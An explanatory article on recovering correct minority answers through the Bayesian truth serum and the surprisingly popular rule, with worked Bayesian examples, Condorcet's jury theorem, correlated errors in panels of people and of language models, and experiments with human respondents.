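# Surprisingly popular answers: recovering a correct minority view when most respondents, or most AI models, share an error

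## Why a majority can be wrong, and what a second question adds

A surprisingly popular answer is one that is more common than the respondents predicted. The idea is meant for questions of fact where nobody has an answer key and the most common answer may be wrong. Each respondent gets two questions: what is the answer, and how will the others answer? In 2004, Dražen Prelec of MIT used this pair of questions in a scoring method he called the Bayesian truth serum. In 2017, he, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy used the same pair to choose an answer, a method known as the surprisingly popular rule. Both methods were designed for human respondents, but researchers have since tried the idea on machine classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) and language models. Developers now often ask several models the same question, or ask one model several times, and take a vote.

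Voting is a sensible default, but the old theorem that supports it depends on a condition that panels of people and panels of models both tend to violate.

### Condorcet's theorem and its condition

The Marquis de Condorcet published his jury theorem in 1785. It applies to a group that chooses by majority between two answers, one of them correct. It assumes that every voter has the same probability p of being right, that p is greater than one half, and that the voters' successes are independent, so learning that one voter was right doesn't change the odds for any other. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty as the group grows.

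If five voters are each right with probability p = 0.7, the majority is right when three, four or five of them are. Exactly three are right with probability 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309, since there are ten ways to pick the three. Exactly four are right with probability 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360, and all five with probability 0.7⁵ = 0.168. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.837, the sum of the three. The limit follows from the law of large numbers, because the share of correct votes in a huge group settles close to 70%, which is a majority. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, do the same calculation for AI advisers and find that fourteen with 70% accuracy have a correct majority 93.8% of the time. They offer this as a baseline, and add that real AI advisers are rarely independent.

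Independence requires more than a secret ballot, which only stops voters from influencing each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), votes also move together when they have a common cause, such as the same witness reports, the same concepts and methods, or even the same heat or noise in the room. If one voter goes wrong, that is some evidence that the common cause was misleading, so the others are more likely to have gone wrong too. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, make this argument about courts. Condorcet's condition requires that nothing links the jurors' votes except the truth about the defendant, but jurors all hear the same evidence, and if it points the wrong way, it does so for all of them. A larger jury may get better at reading the evidence, but it can't correct for evidence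 that is misleading. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, found that language models' errors are also substantially correlated, even across model families.

### When one question in five misleads

A small change to the example shows how much hangs on the condition. Let each voter be right with probability 0.85 on four fifths of the questions and with probability 0.10 on the remaining fifth, where something leads most people astray. Within each kind of question the voters are still independent. The average accuracy of a voter is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.70, exactly as before. For the majority, the two cases soon part company:

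| Number of voters | Majority right: every voter 70% accurate on every question | Majority right: 85% accurate on four fifths, 10% on the rest | Majority right on the misleading fifth alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 75.7% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 78.0% | 0.9% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 79.8% | 0.03% |
| 21 | 97.4% | 79.99% | below 0.001% |
| without limit | 100% | 80% | 0% |

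Adding voters cannot raise the majority's accuracy above 80%, because as the number of voters grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be right on the ordinary questions but also almost certain to be wrong on the misleading ones.

*Odds Law* (2026) gives the general result. If shared causes make individual voters' accuracy vary from question to question, the probability that a very large majority is wrong equals the probability that those causes push individual accuracy below one half. The paper also gives a formula for how many independent voters would have a vote share as steady as a correlated crowd's. In the example, the correlation between any two voters' successes is 0.43, so an unlimited crowd is equivalent by this measure to about 2.3 independent voters.

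The ceiling comes from questions on which most voters share a misconception, because adding voters makes the majority more likely to choose the wrong answer. Correlation alone does not create it. If voters had been right 55% of the time on the difficult fifth of questions, their successes would still have been correlated, but the majority's accuracy would still have approached 100%, only slowly.

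The example is artificial, but one measured case closely resembles it. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports figures for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which repeatedly judged whether pieces of coding work met set criteria. On 80.2% of the criteria, a single call was more likely to be right than wrong. On the other 19.8%, a single call gave the correct verdict 10.5% of the time, a majority vote of three calls 6.5%, of five 4.4% and of seven 2.4%. With nine votes the figure is zero by construction, because the same nine runs were used to sort the criteria into the two groups. The sorting probably exaggerates the fall at seven votes as well. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) had already described how extra calls raise accuracy on easy queries and lower it on difficult ones, so that overall accuracy can rise and then fall.

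It follows that a voter's average accuracy is a poor guide to the majority's accuracy. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) works out five cases in which a single vote is right three quarters of the time. As votes are added, the majority's accuracy may stay constant, fall quickly, dip and later pass its starting value, rise and then fall, or rise slowly. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) records actual runs in which a model that is worse on a single call overtakes a better one after voting. The paper proposes taking two responses to each question in a test set and noting whether both are correct. In the example with the misleading fifth, two voters are both right on 58% of the questions, compared with 49% if they were independent, and the excess indicates that accuracy varies from question to question.

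But without an answer key, there are only the votes to go by, and as Sasahara and colleagues point out, a panel that is unanimously wrong looks the same as one that is unanimously right. When five independent advisers, each 70% accurate, all agree, they are right 98.6% of the time. In the example where a fifth of the questions are misleading, five voters who all agree are right only 75.0% of the time, compared with 78.0% for majorities of five in general. Unanimity slightly lowers the chance that the majority is right there, because the misleading questions produce it more often than the ordinary ones do.

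### What respondents know about each other

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) give the standard example of a shared misconception in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*. They asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and most said yes, although the capital is Harrisburg. The researchers suppose that these respondents recalled only that Philadelphia is a large, historically significant city in Pennsylvania and concluded that it must be the capital. The minority who said no probably also knew that the capital is Harrisburg, but a majority vote discards that knowledge.

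Giving more weight to the answers of people who say they are confident does not correct the error here. In a survey at MIT, those who said yes and those who said no were about equally confident, so the weighting still favored the wrong answer. The two groups differed in whether they expected others to agree with them. Those who said yes thought that most people would, while those who said no also expected a very high percentage of yes answers, as MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds* recounts. Those who said no had information that they knew was not widely known. People who expect to be in the minority "deserve some extra attention", Prelec told MIT News.

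This method requires distinguishing two kinds of report. A respondent's own answer to the question is a *vote*, and the fraction of respondents who give a particular answer is its *vote share*. A respondent's forecast of the vote shares among the other respondents is a *meta-prediction*. Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues make the same distinction in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, but call the two reports the vote and the prediction. The term "meta-prediction" avoids confusion with a forecast about the world. In the MIT survey, the second question was roughly, "What percentage of other people do you think thought the statement was true?"

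To explain why the answers to that question contain useful information, Prelec and colleagues consider two possible worlds, one in which Philadelphia is the capital and one in which it is not. They compare a respondent to someone who sees one toss of a biased coin without knowing which of two coins was tossed. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

Before consulting any private evidence, all respondents think it 70% likely that Philadelphia is the capital. This is the *common prior*, the belief that everyone is assumed to share if nobody has private evidence. It reflects what everybody knows and knows that the others know, such as the size of the city.

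Each respondent has one piece of evidence, a *private signal*, whose probability depends on the true answer. One person may vaguely remember Harrisburg in connection with the state government, while another has no such memory and so no evidence against Philadelphia. Suppose that if Philadelphia were the capital, 90% of people would have a signal that leads them to vote yes and 10% one that leads them to vote no. If it were not the capital, 65% would vote yes and 35% no. Respondents know these percentages but do not know whether Philadelphia is the capital. Once the true answer is fixed, one person's signal is independent of another's.

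Yes wins the vote in both worlds, so the majority verdict of a large crowd is right exactly when the prior was right, which is 70% of the time. The crowd's private evidence has no influence on the verdict. A single respondent is right with probability 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.735. This is a more severe version of the problem with the misleading fifth, because the large majority is now less reliable than one of its members.

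What a respondent should believe after seeing the signal follows from Bayes' rule: multiply the prior probability of each possibility by the probability of the evidence if that possibility were true, then divide by the total so that the results add up to one. For someone whose signal leads to a yes vote, the probability that Philadelphia is the capital is

(0.7 × 0.90) / (0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.65) = 0.630 / 0.825 = 0.764.

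For someone whose signal leads to a no vote, it is

(0.7 × 0.10) / (0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.35) = 0.070 / 0.175 = 0.40.

Both vote for the answer they think more likely. The "no" voter gives "no" a probability of only 0.60, so weighting the votes by confidence would make the result worse in this example, raising the "yes" side from 65% of the votes to 70% of the weighted total.

Now the second question. A respondent who is unsure which world is the real one should expect a yes share somewhere between 65% and 90%, closer to the figure for the world that he or she thinks more likely. The yes-voter predicts

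0.764 × 90% + 0.236 × 65% = 84.1%,

and the no-voter predicts

0.40 × 90% + 0.60 × 65% = 75%.

So the no-voter also expects yes to win comfortably. The two meta-predictions differ because each respondent's own signal is also evidence about the signals other people received. This is hard for respondents, who must know how people would vote in a world that may not be the actual one and then do the arithmetic correctly. Prelec and colleagues concede that real people may not conform to the idealised model.

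Philadelphia is in fact not the capital. In a large crowd the real yes share is therefore 65%, and the average meta-prediction weights the two groups by their actual sizes:

0.65 × 84.1% + 0.35 × 75% = 80.9%.

Respondents expected about 81% to say yes, but only 65% did. The Bayesian truth serum and the surprisingly popular rule both use this 16-percentage-point gap.

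## 2004: the Bayesian truth serum

Prelec's first concern was honesty. His 2004 paper in *Science*, *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, dealt with questions about opinions, tastes and private behavior. Respondents may have a motive to distort their answers, or may not bother to think about them, and the survey's administrator cannot tell. The administrator has no answer key that shows, for example, whether a particular person has ever exaggerated a tax deduction. Weaver and Prelec (2013) point out in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* that an administrator with such a key would not need the survey.

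Paying people for agreeing with each other, the obvious substitute, discourages honest minority answers. In the Philadelphia example, a no-voter expects 75% of the crowd to say yes, so a bonus for matching other people encourages that voter to say yes too. *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (Goel, 2023) recounts the stronger result that, under simple payments for agreement, the best strategies are always uninformative, such as everybody reporting the same value.

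*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposed one solution, called peer prediction. A rater reports only a signal, such as a good or bad experience with a product. The system calculates what a person with that signal should expect another rater to report, and pays the first rater according to how accurate that expectation proves to be. This calculation requires the raters' common prior, which people who run surveys seldom know. Prelec instead asked respondents to state their expectations themselves. They still need to share a prior, but the scorer doesn't need to know it.

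### The two scores

Each respondent casts a vote and gives a meta-prediction for every possible answer. Let x_k be the vote share of answer k, and let y_rk be the share that respondent r predicted for it. Let ȳ_k be the geometric mean of all the respondents' predictions for k, which one gets by averaging the logarithms of the predictions and then undoing the logarithm. A respondent r who votes for k receives

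information score = ln(x_k / ȳ_k)

prediction score = the sum, over all answers j, of x_j × ln(y_rj / x_j)

BTS score = information score + α × prediction score.

Everyone who votes for k gets the same information score, which is positive if k is more common than the crowd predicted and negative if it is less common. The prediction score depends on the respondent's own forecast. It is zero if the forecast matches the real vote shares exactly and negative otherwise. This score gives people a reason to take the second question seriously. It uses a standard logarithmic form, under which respondents do best, on average, by stating what they really expect.

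The weight α can be any positive number and sets how much the forecast counts toward the score relative to the vote. With α = 1, all respondents' scores add up to zero, so one respondent can gain points only if others lose them.

In the Philadelphia example, 65% voted yes and 35% no. The geometric mean of the predictions is 80.8% for yes and 18.6% for no. The information scores are therefore

"yes": ln(0.65 / 0.808) = −0.22

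"no": ln(0.35 / 0.186) = +0.63.

The yes-voters predicted 84.1% yes, which gives them a prediction score of −0.11. The no-voters predicted 75%, which was closer to the actual share, and their prediction score is −0.02. With α = 1, the total scores are −0.33 for each yes-voter and +0.61 for each no-voter. Weighted by group size, the totals sum to zero.

### Why honesty pays

Respondents do not know the truth when they answer, so they can rely only on the score they expect given their own signal. The table gives each answer's information score in both possible worlds, and the average score that each kind of voter expects if everyone else is honest.

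| Answer given | Score if Philadelphia is the capital | Score if it is not | What a yes-voter expects | What a no-voter expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | +0.079 | −0.217 | +0.009 | −0.099 |
| "No" | −0.510 | +0.630 | −0.240 | +0.174 |

Each kind of voter expects to earn more by answering honestly. This includes the yes-voter, who expects to earn barely more than zero and will in fact lose.

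Weaver and Prelec explain the result with the tax question. People who have exaggerated their deductions give higher estimates of how common the practice is than people who have not, and both groups know they disagree. Someone who has exaggerated therefore expects the average prediction to fall between the two groups' estimates, below their own. Since they believe their own estimate is right, they should expect "yes" to be more common than predicted. Someone who has not exaggerated should expect the same of "no", by the same reasoning. Everyone should therefore expect other people to underestimate how common their own answer is, whether or not they think it is the majority answer.

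In the Philadelphia example, a no-voter expects 25% of the crowd to say no but expects the average prediction of "no" to be only 18.2%, because most of the crowd will be yes-voters, who predict 15.9%. A yes-voter expects 84.1% to say yes and the average prediction of "yes" to be 82.6%.

BTS relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about other people's, and a good deal of research shows that they do. Weaver and Prelec cite a 1977 experiment in which researchers asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a sign that read "Repent". Students who were willing expected more of their fellow students to be willing than those who refused did. Psychologists first called this a "false consensus" and attributed it to self-centeredness. The psychologist Robyn Dawes later argued that it is a reasonable inference from a sample of one, and BTS depends on his reading being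 roughly right.

The tax story explains the direction of the effect, but a proof has to deal with the logarithms. It helps to ask what one person's "no" would be worth to somebody else as evidence. Suppose Philadelphia is not the capital. A yes-voter gives that truth a probability of 0.236. On learning that one other person had a no signal, the yes-voter would raise the probability to 0.52, which is 2.2 times as high. A no-voter who learned the same thing would go from 0.60 to 0.84, or 1.4 times as high. By Bayes' rule, these factors are the same as the real share of "no" divided by each group's prediction of it, 0.35/0.159 and 0.35/0.25. The information score is the average of their logarithms across the crowd:

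0.65 × ln 2.2 + 0.35 × ln 1.4 = 0.63.

So the information score measures how far an answer, taken as evidence, would move the other respondents toward the truth.

When a respondent is paired with any one peer, claiming a signal amounts to submitting the forecast about the world that someone would make if they knew both the claimed signal and the peer's. The respondent's score is the logarithm of the probability this forecast gave to the truth, minus a term for the peer's own belief, which the respondent cannot affect. Under a logarithmic score, forecasters do best on average by giving their real probabilities. A respondent who claims their actual signal submits the probabilities they would hold if they also knew the peer's signal, so claiming it gives the best average score. This holds for every possible peer, and so for the average over all of them.

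Under the Bayesian truth serum, honest reporting is a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, meaning that if everyone else is honest, nobody can raise their expected score by being dishonest. The proof uses each of the method's main assumptions. Signals must be independent given the truth, or the evidence from two people would not combine so simply. Respondents must share a prior, or their predictions would differ for reasons unrelated to their signals. Different signals must lead to different expectations about the crowd, and the crowd must be so large that one person's vote and forecast hardly change the shares.

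Weaver and Prelec acknowledge how unlikely this is in a real survey. They write that the idea of a belief people held before consulting their own preference "probably has little psychological reality". People who give the same answer also make quite different predictions, which the theory does not allow.

### Other equilibria and small groups

Honesty is not the only equilibrium, because the formula does not depend on what "yes" and "no" mean. If everyone in the Philadelphia crowd reversed their vote and swapped their predictions to match, they would all get the same scores as they would by being honest, and nobody would gain by being the only one to go back to the truth. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026), which uses BTS as a training reward for a language model, proves that a group that agrees in advance on a symmetric answering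 rule cannot get a higher information score than it would by telling the truth. Strangers who fill in a survey separately would also find it hard to agree on such a rule, so honesty is the natural thing for them to expect of one another.

Small groups are a more serious problem because honesty may not be an equilibrium in them. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) gives an example with three respondents, each of whom has a "high" or "low" signal. The probability of a high signal is 0.8 in one state of the world, which is 70% likely, and 0.1 in the other. A respondent with a high signal expects a total score of −0.45 for reporting "high" and +0.30 for reporting "low". With the same prior and a very large crowd, the expected scores are +0.19 for honesty and −0.24 for lying.

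With three people, each vote share in the calculation comes from a single vote, and the finite-group version of the formula pads the vote count to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. The padded share of "high" can therefore only be one third or two thirds. Respondents with a high signal predict 76%, so "high" appears less common than predicted even when that single vote is for "high". A larger group fixes this, but the required size depends on the prior, which the scorer does not know. Another practical problem with BTS is that anyone who predicts 0% or 100% risks an unlimited loss.

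Witkowski and Parkes's robust version asks the same two questions and works with any group of three or more. To score Ann's vote, the system picks two other respondents, Ben and Carl. It takes Ben's prediction of the share of "high" votes and shifts it up if Ann voted high, or down if she voted low. The size of the shift is the distance from Ben's prediction to 0 or 100%, whichever is closer. The system then uses the shifted figure, written as a fraction y, as a forecast of Carl's vote. Ann's score is 2y − y² if Carl voted high and 1 − y² if he voted low. Her own prediction gets a second score by the same rule.

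Under this quadratic rule, a forecast's expected loss is the square of its distance from the forecaster's true belief, so Ann does best when the shifted figure is as close as possible to her own belief. Ben's prediction reflects only his own signal. If Ann knew Ben's signal as well as her own, her belief would be above his prediction when her signal was high and below it when her signal was low. So an honest vote always moves the figure toward her belief, and a lie moves it away. In the example with three respondents, someone with a high signal now expects to score 0.79 with an honest vote and 0.66 with a lie. Total scores lie between 0 and 2, so no respondent ever has to pay.

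The robust version handles only questions with two possible answers, though Mytsyk and colleagues note that later work extended the guarantee to more. It is also easier for a group to exploit. If everyone votes high and predicts that 100% will do so, everyone receives the maximum of 2, whereas an honest respondent with a high signal expects about 1.6. For groups of four or more, Witkowski and Parkes propose leaving out one respondent at random and giving that person whatever remains of a fixed budget. Honesty then pays at least as well as any other equilibrium. But they add that no method of this kind can eliminate the other equilibria without some trusted reports.

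### Tests with people

Few survey respondents will work through the proof, so most must either trust that honest answers earn them more or learn it from their payments. Weaver and Prelec tested both in five experiments. In four of them, people said which brand names, historical figures, scientific terms and other items they recognized, and a third of the items did not exist. The rate at which people claimed to recognize these invented items measures untruthfulness, whether from lying or carelessness.

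In the first experiment, 133 participants said which of 72 items they recognized, some of which were invented. In the BTS groups, the third of participants with the highest scores won $25 each, and participants were told only that the scoring rewarded honesty and came from an MIT professor who had published it in *Science*. In the other groups, a random third won the money. Some participants also got ten cents for every item they claimed to recognize. Without BTS, this bonus raised claims to recognize invented items from 20% to 42%. With BTS, the figure was 14% with or without the bonus. Recognition of the real items stayed at about 57% under BTS, close to the control group's 58%, so the scoring had not simply taught people to say no.

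That result could still have come from a promise backed by a famous name. In the second experiment, 117 students therefore saw what each answer had earned as soon as they gave it, and the bonus rose to 25 cents an item. Students claimed to recognize invented items 55% of the time with the bonus alone and 16% of the time with the bonus and BTS together. In the combined group, the rate fell by roughly 18 percentage points during the survey, which suggests that people learned from the payments.

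The 27 participants in the third experiment were told nothing about honesty or how the payments worked. They made no predictions, since the payments came from the scores of the previous experiment. At first they claimed no fewer invented items than people without BTS, but by the last quarter of the survey they were claiming fewer than the earlier control group. The sample is very small, but this is the best evidence in the series that the scores themselves can change behavior, because nobody had promised the participants that honesty would earn them more.

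A fourth experiment compared BTS with a signed oath to tell the truth, and both groups were paid a bonus for exaggerating. Participants under oath claimed to recognize 52% of the invented items, compared with 21% for those under BTS. Because every participant had either the oath or BTS, there was no baseline, and the oath may still have reduced false claims. In the fifth experiment, participants voted on whether everyone should give $4 to the National Endowment for the Arts, a US agency that funds arts projects. When the vote was binding, 44% were in favor, compared with 76% when it was hypothetical and 47% when it was hypothetical with BTS payments. An earlier experiment by other researchers had found that BTS reduced this kind of exaggeration without eliminating it, and Weaver and Prelec could not say why their result was stronger.

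Researchers also tested BTS in a survey, published in 2012, that asked 2,155 psychologists at major US universities to say anonymously whether they had engaged in any of ten questionable research practices. They told one group that the size of a donation to a charity of each respondent's choice would depend on how truthful the answers were according to BTS scoring. The control group's donations did not depend on their answers. In the BTS group, 22.5% admitted that they had stopped collecting data early because they had the result they wanted, compared with 15.6% in the control group. Admissions of presenting an unexpected finding as a prediction were also higher, at 35.0% compared with 27.0%. The difference was small for most of the other practices. For falsifying data, the rates were 1.7% and 0.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. The answers cannot be checked, so treating the higher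 rates as a sign of more honest answers assumes that people seldom confess to things they have not done. The BTS group also received a stronger appeal to tell the truth, and the design could not separate the effect of that appeal from the effect of the donation incentive.

The largest test was *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (Frank, Cebrian and colleagues, 2017). Nearly 4,000 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, flipped a coin five times in private and earned a cent for every head they reported. Honest reports should be 50% tails. The control group reported 43% tails, and the BTS group, in which the top third of scorers earned an extra 50 cents, reported 47%. About 3,000 others rolled dice and earned more for reporting higher numbers. BTS again brought the reports closer to those expected from a fair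 die, but didn't close the gap completely. Letting some participants in the dice experiment see the current score of each answer before choosing made no significant difference to the numbers they reported.

The result is useful to anyone who runs surveys, but it is not much of a test of the theory, because one person's toss of a fair coin is no evidence about anybody else's. If everyone answered honestly, heads and tails would each be about as common as predicted and score about zero, so the formula would give no reason to prefer the truth. Frank and colleagues found that people who reported more heads also predicted more heads from others. Fair tosses cannot produce such a link, so it presumably comes from people who exaggerate and expect others to do the same. The participants had read that an algorithm "for detecting truth telling" would score them, and that announcement may well account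 for most of the improvement.

### Honest answers and true answers

The equilibrium proof shows that BTS rewards honesty, but it does not show that a high score marks the true answer. The proof concerns what respondents can expect before the truth is known, so honest respondents can still lose points. The yes-voters in the Philadelphia example were honest and lost 0.22. Had Philadelphia been the capital, the no-voters would have lost 0.51 despite being equally honest. Weaver and Prelec compare this to a school test, where a wrong answer does not show that the student meant to get it wrong. On matters of taste, there is no single true answer for a high score to mark, because different answers are true for different people.

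On a question of fact, a high score can show who had the best evidence. If the crowd is large and honest, the assumptions hold and α = 1, the difference between two respondents' total scores is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they gave to the true state of the world. In the example, the no-voters are ahead by 0.93, which is ln(0.60/0.236). The best scores go to the people whose private evidence pointed most strongly to the truth, so the scorer can identify them without knowing the truth. This makes BTS of interest beyond opinion surveys. MIT's *Bayesian truth serum*, a page on the research there, lists projects on chess, medical diagnoses and political forecasting, where an answer can be right or wrong. But the score only ranks respondents against each other, so the top scorer in a badly informed crowd may still be wrong.

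The experiments with invented items give some support to the claim about truth. In the group that had BTS payments and no bonus for exaggerating, people with higher total scores were better at telling real items from invented ones (a correlation of 0.69). But more than half of that group claimed to know the term "interjunction", and 43% claimed to know a film called *Sister Act 3: Soul Remedy*. Neither exists, but both resemble things that do, and BTS payments hardly changed the rates. Weaver and Prelec therefore think it likely that many of these people sincerely believed they knew them, a mistake that an incentive to be honest cannot correct.

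The score can also favor a false answer when people are not honest. In the first experiment, one group received a bonus for claiming to recognize items, but no BTS payments. When Weaver and Prelec later computed that group's information scores, claiming to recognize an invented item scored +0.23 on average, and denying it scored +0.08. Participants had exaggerated a good deal but had not expected others to exaggerate so much, so the false answer was surprisingly common.

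## 2017: the surprisingly popular rule

The Bayesian truth serum pays respondents based on scores that also show whose evidence pointed most strongly to the truth. In 2017, Prelec and colleagues made this by-product the goal. Their rule for a question with two possible answers needs no payments or logarithms: choose the answer whose vote share is higher than its average predicted share. The two vote shares add up to 100%, as do the two predicted shares, so if one answer is more common than predicted, the other must be less common by the same amount.

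The rule works on a single question and needs no record of how well the respondents did on earlier ones, so it can be used for legal or historical disputes and by panels that judge scientific or artistic merit. Prediction markets, in which people trade contracts on future events, also let a well-informed minority override the majority, but somebody must eventually learn the outcome to settle the contracts.

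### Why people underestimate the true answer

The proof assumes that people vote yes when they think yes is likely enough, so yes-voters give yes a higher probability than no-voters do. The prior probability of yes is the expected average of their probabilities, so it lies between the two groups. Learning that somebody voted yes should therefore raise the probability of yes above the prior. By Bayes' rule, this means yes votes are more common when yes is true than when it is false. The same holds for no. In the Philadelphia example, "no" gets 35% of the vote if it is true and only 10% if it is false, although it loses either way.

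As before, each respondent predicts a weighted average of the vote shares in the two worlds. The true answer's share is higher in the real world than in the other one. A weighted average cannot exceed the higher share, so nobody overestimates the vote for the true answer. Everyone who is less than certain of the truth underestimates it, because they give some weight to the lower share. The true answer therefore gets more votes than respondents predict on average.

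*Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) states the same result as an ordering. In the example, the figures from lowest to highest are the yes share if "no" is true (65%), the no-voters' prediction (75%), the yes-voters' prediction (84.1%), and the yes share if "yes" is true (90%). The average prediction must fall between 65% and 90%, whatever the mix of yes- and no-voters. If Philadelphia were the capital, the average would be 0.90 × 84.1% + 0.10 × 75% = 83.2%.

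| | Philadelphia is not the capital | Philadelphia is the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Actual yes share | 65% | 90% |
| Average predicted yes share | 80.9% | 83.2% |
| Majority answer | Yes (wrong) | Yes (right) |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No (right) | Yes (right) |

In effect, the rule replaces the 50% threshold of a majority vote with the share of votes one would expect from common knowledge alone, before seeing any private evidence. With these voters, the expected share for "yes" is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 65% = 82.5%, so "yes" is surprisingly popular only if more than 82.5% of people choose it.

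### Why confidence is not enough

Prelec and colleagues prove that no formula based only on votes and confidence can do the job of the surprisingly popular rule, even with ideal respondents. This rules out replacing predictions, which are extra work for respondents, with confidence, which seems more natural to ask about. Their counterexample compares the Philadelphia question with the question of whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is). For each question they imagine two biased coins, one for the world where the answer is yes and one for the world where it is no. Every respondent privately tosses the coin for the real world, votes according to how it lands, and uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely that vote is to be right.

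| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of yes | 7/12 | 1/3 |
| Yes votes if yes is true | 20/21 | 2/3 |
| Yes votes if no is true | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| True answer | No | Yes |
| Actual yes votes | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Confidence of yes-voters | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Confidence of no-voters | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| Yes-voters' prediction of yes votes | 6/7 | 1/2 |
| No-voters' prediction of yes votes | 5/7 | 1/4 |
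| Average predicted yes votes | 81% | 42% |

The votes and confidence levels are identical for both questions, but the right answers differ, so any formula that uses only votes and confidence must get one of the two questions wrong. Weighting votes by confidence gives "yes" both times, while choosing the more confident side gives "no" both times. The predictions separate the two cases because the 67% "yes" vote is well below the 81% that people expected for Philadelphia and well above the 42% they expected for Columbia.

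The general theorem covers any number of answers and an unlimited number of respondents. For any set of votes and confidence levels, and any answer that no respondent has ruled out completely, one can construct a prior and a set of coins under which that answer is true and the respondents would have reported exactly the same things. Votes and confidence levels don't include how common each kind of evidence was expected to be. Two thirds of people had evidence for "yes" in both cases, but one would have expected five sixths for Philadelphia and only one third for Columbia. These expectations cannot be inferred from confidence levels, because a person can be 67% sure of something whether the evidence behind it is common or rare.

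### Questions with more than two answers

With three or more answers, several can be more common than predicted, and the one that exceeds its predicted share by the most may be wrong. In an example with invented numbers, respondents say whether the capital of Australia is Sydney, Melbourne or Canberra, and the prior probabilities are 50%, 25% and 25%. If the capital were Sydney, the votes would split 85%, 12% and 3% in that order. If it were Melbourne, they would split 38%, 60% and 2%. The capital is actually Canberra, and the votes split 45%, 45% and 10%.

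| Answer | Vote share | Average predicted share | Difference | Prediction-normalized vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 45% | 59.8% | −14.8 points | 0.71 |
| Melbourne | 45% | 35.5% | +9.5 points | 1.40 |
| Canberra | 10% | 4.8% | +5.2 points | 2.22 |

Melbourne has the largest gap in percentage points. To find the right answer, Prelec and colleagues calculate what they call the *prediction-normalized vote*. Let x_k be the vote share of answer k, and let g(i|k) be the share that people who voted for k predict, on average, for answer i. Then

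V(k) = x_k × the sum, over all answers i, of g(i|k) / g(k|i).

The answer with the highest V wins. Each term in the sum divides what k-voters predict for i by what i-voters predict for k. By Bayes' rule, this ratio is how common i's kind of evidence was expected to be relative to k's. The ratios add up to one divided by the expected share of k, so V is an answer's actual share divided by the share people would have expected from common knowledge. Canberra got 10% of the votes against an expected 4.5%, so its V is 2.22.

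V is also the factor by which private evidence multiplied a voter's probability for the true answer. Canberra voters have the highest V because they gave the truth the highest probability, so the formula, like the BTS score, identifies the best-informed voters. In the original Philadelphia example, V is 0.79 for "yes" and 2.0 for "no", so the formula selects "no", as the simpler rule does.

As Hosseini and colleagues state it, the guarantee requires that those who vote for an answer give it a higher probability than any other voters do. Prelec and colleagues show how this condition can fail. Suppose the first of three answers is true and its voters give it a probability of 0.40, while voters for the second answer give that answer 0.55 and the first 0.45. The second group has the best evidence for the truth but still votes for the second answer, so the formula selects it. This cannot happen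 with two answers, because thinking one more likely means thinking the other less likely.

Another complication arises when there are more possible answers than kinds of evidence. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be any of three: A, which lands heads two thirds of the time, B, which lands tails two thirds of the time, or C, which is fair. The real coin is C, and each respondent sees one toss of it. Their reports split evenly, so an outsider can tell that the real coin is fair, but doesn't know which of the three names belongs to the fair one. Prelec and colleagues sketch a solution, without a formal proof, in which respondents also say how likely they think each coin is. Combined with the predictions, these probabilities show the bias of every coin, and only C's bias matches the reported tosses.

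### Seven studies with people

Prelec and colleagues ran seven studies on four topics. In each study, respondents chose between two answers, or gave answers that the researchers could reduce to two, and predicted how others would answer.

Three studies used the same 50 statements, one for each US state, naming the state's most populous city as its capital. The respondents were 51 business students at MIT, 32 Princeton students and 33 other members of the MIT community. The last group also gave their confidence, from 50% to 100%. The SP rule led to 48% fewer wrong decisions than a majority vote. These questions suit the method well, because someone who knows the real capital can easily guess why other people would choose the biggest city.

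The study of general knowledge tested a wider range of errors. Thirty-nine people from Mechanical Turk judged 80 statements about history, science, geography and language. The researchers had used pilot surveys to select statements on which the majority was right about half the time. For example, only 10% of pilot respondents correctly rejected the claim that Japan has the world's highest life expectancy. The SP rule reduced errors by only 14% (P = 0.031). The average prediction was between 40% and 60% for 81% of the statements, compared with 22% of the questions in the other studies. When people predict an even split, the SP answer is the same as the majority answer, so the rule could rarely change the verdict. This was also the only study with Mechanical Turk respondents, so it is hard to tell whether the subject or the respondents caused the smaller improvement.

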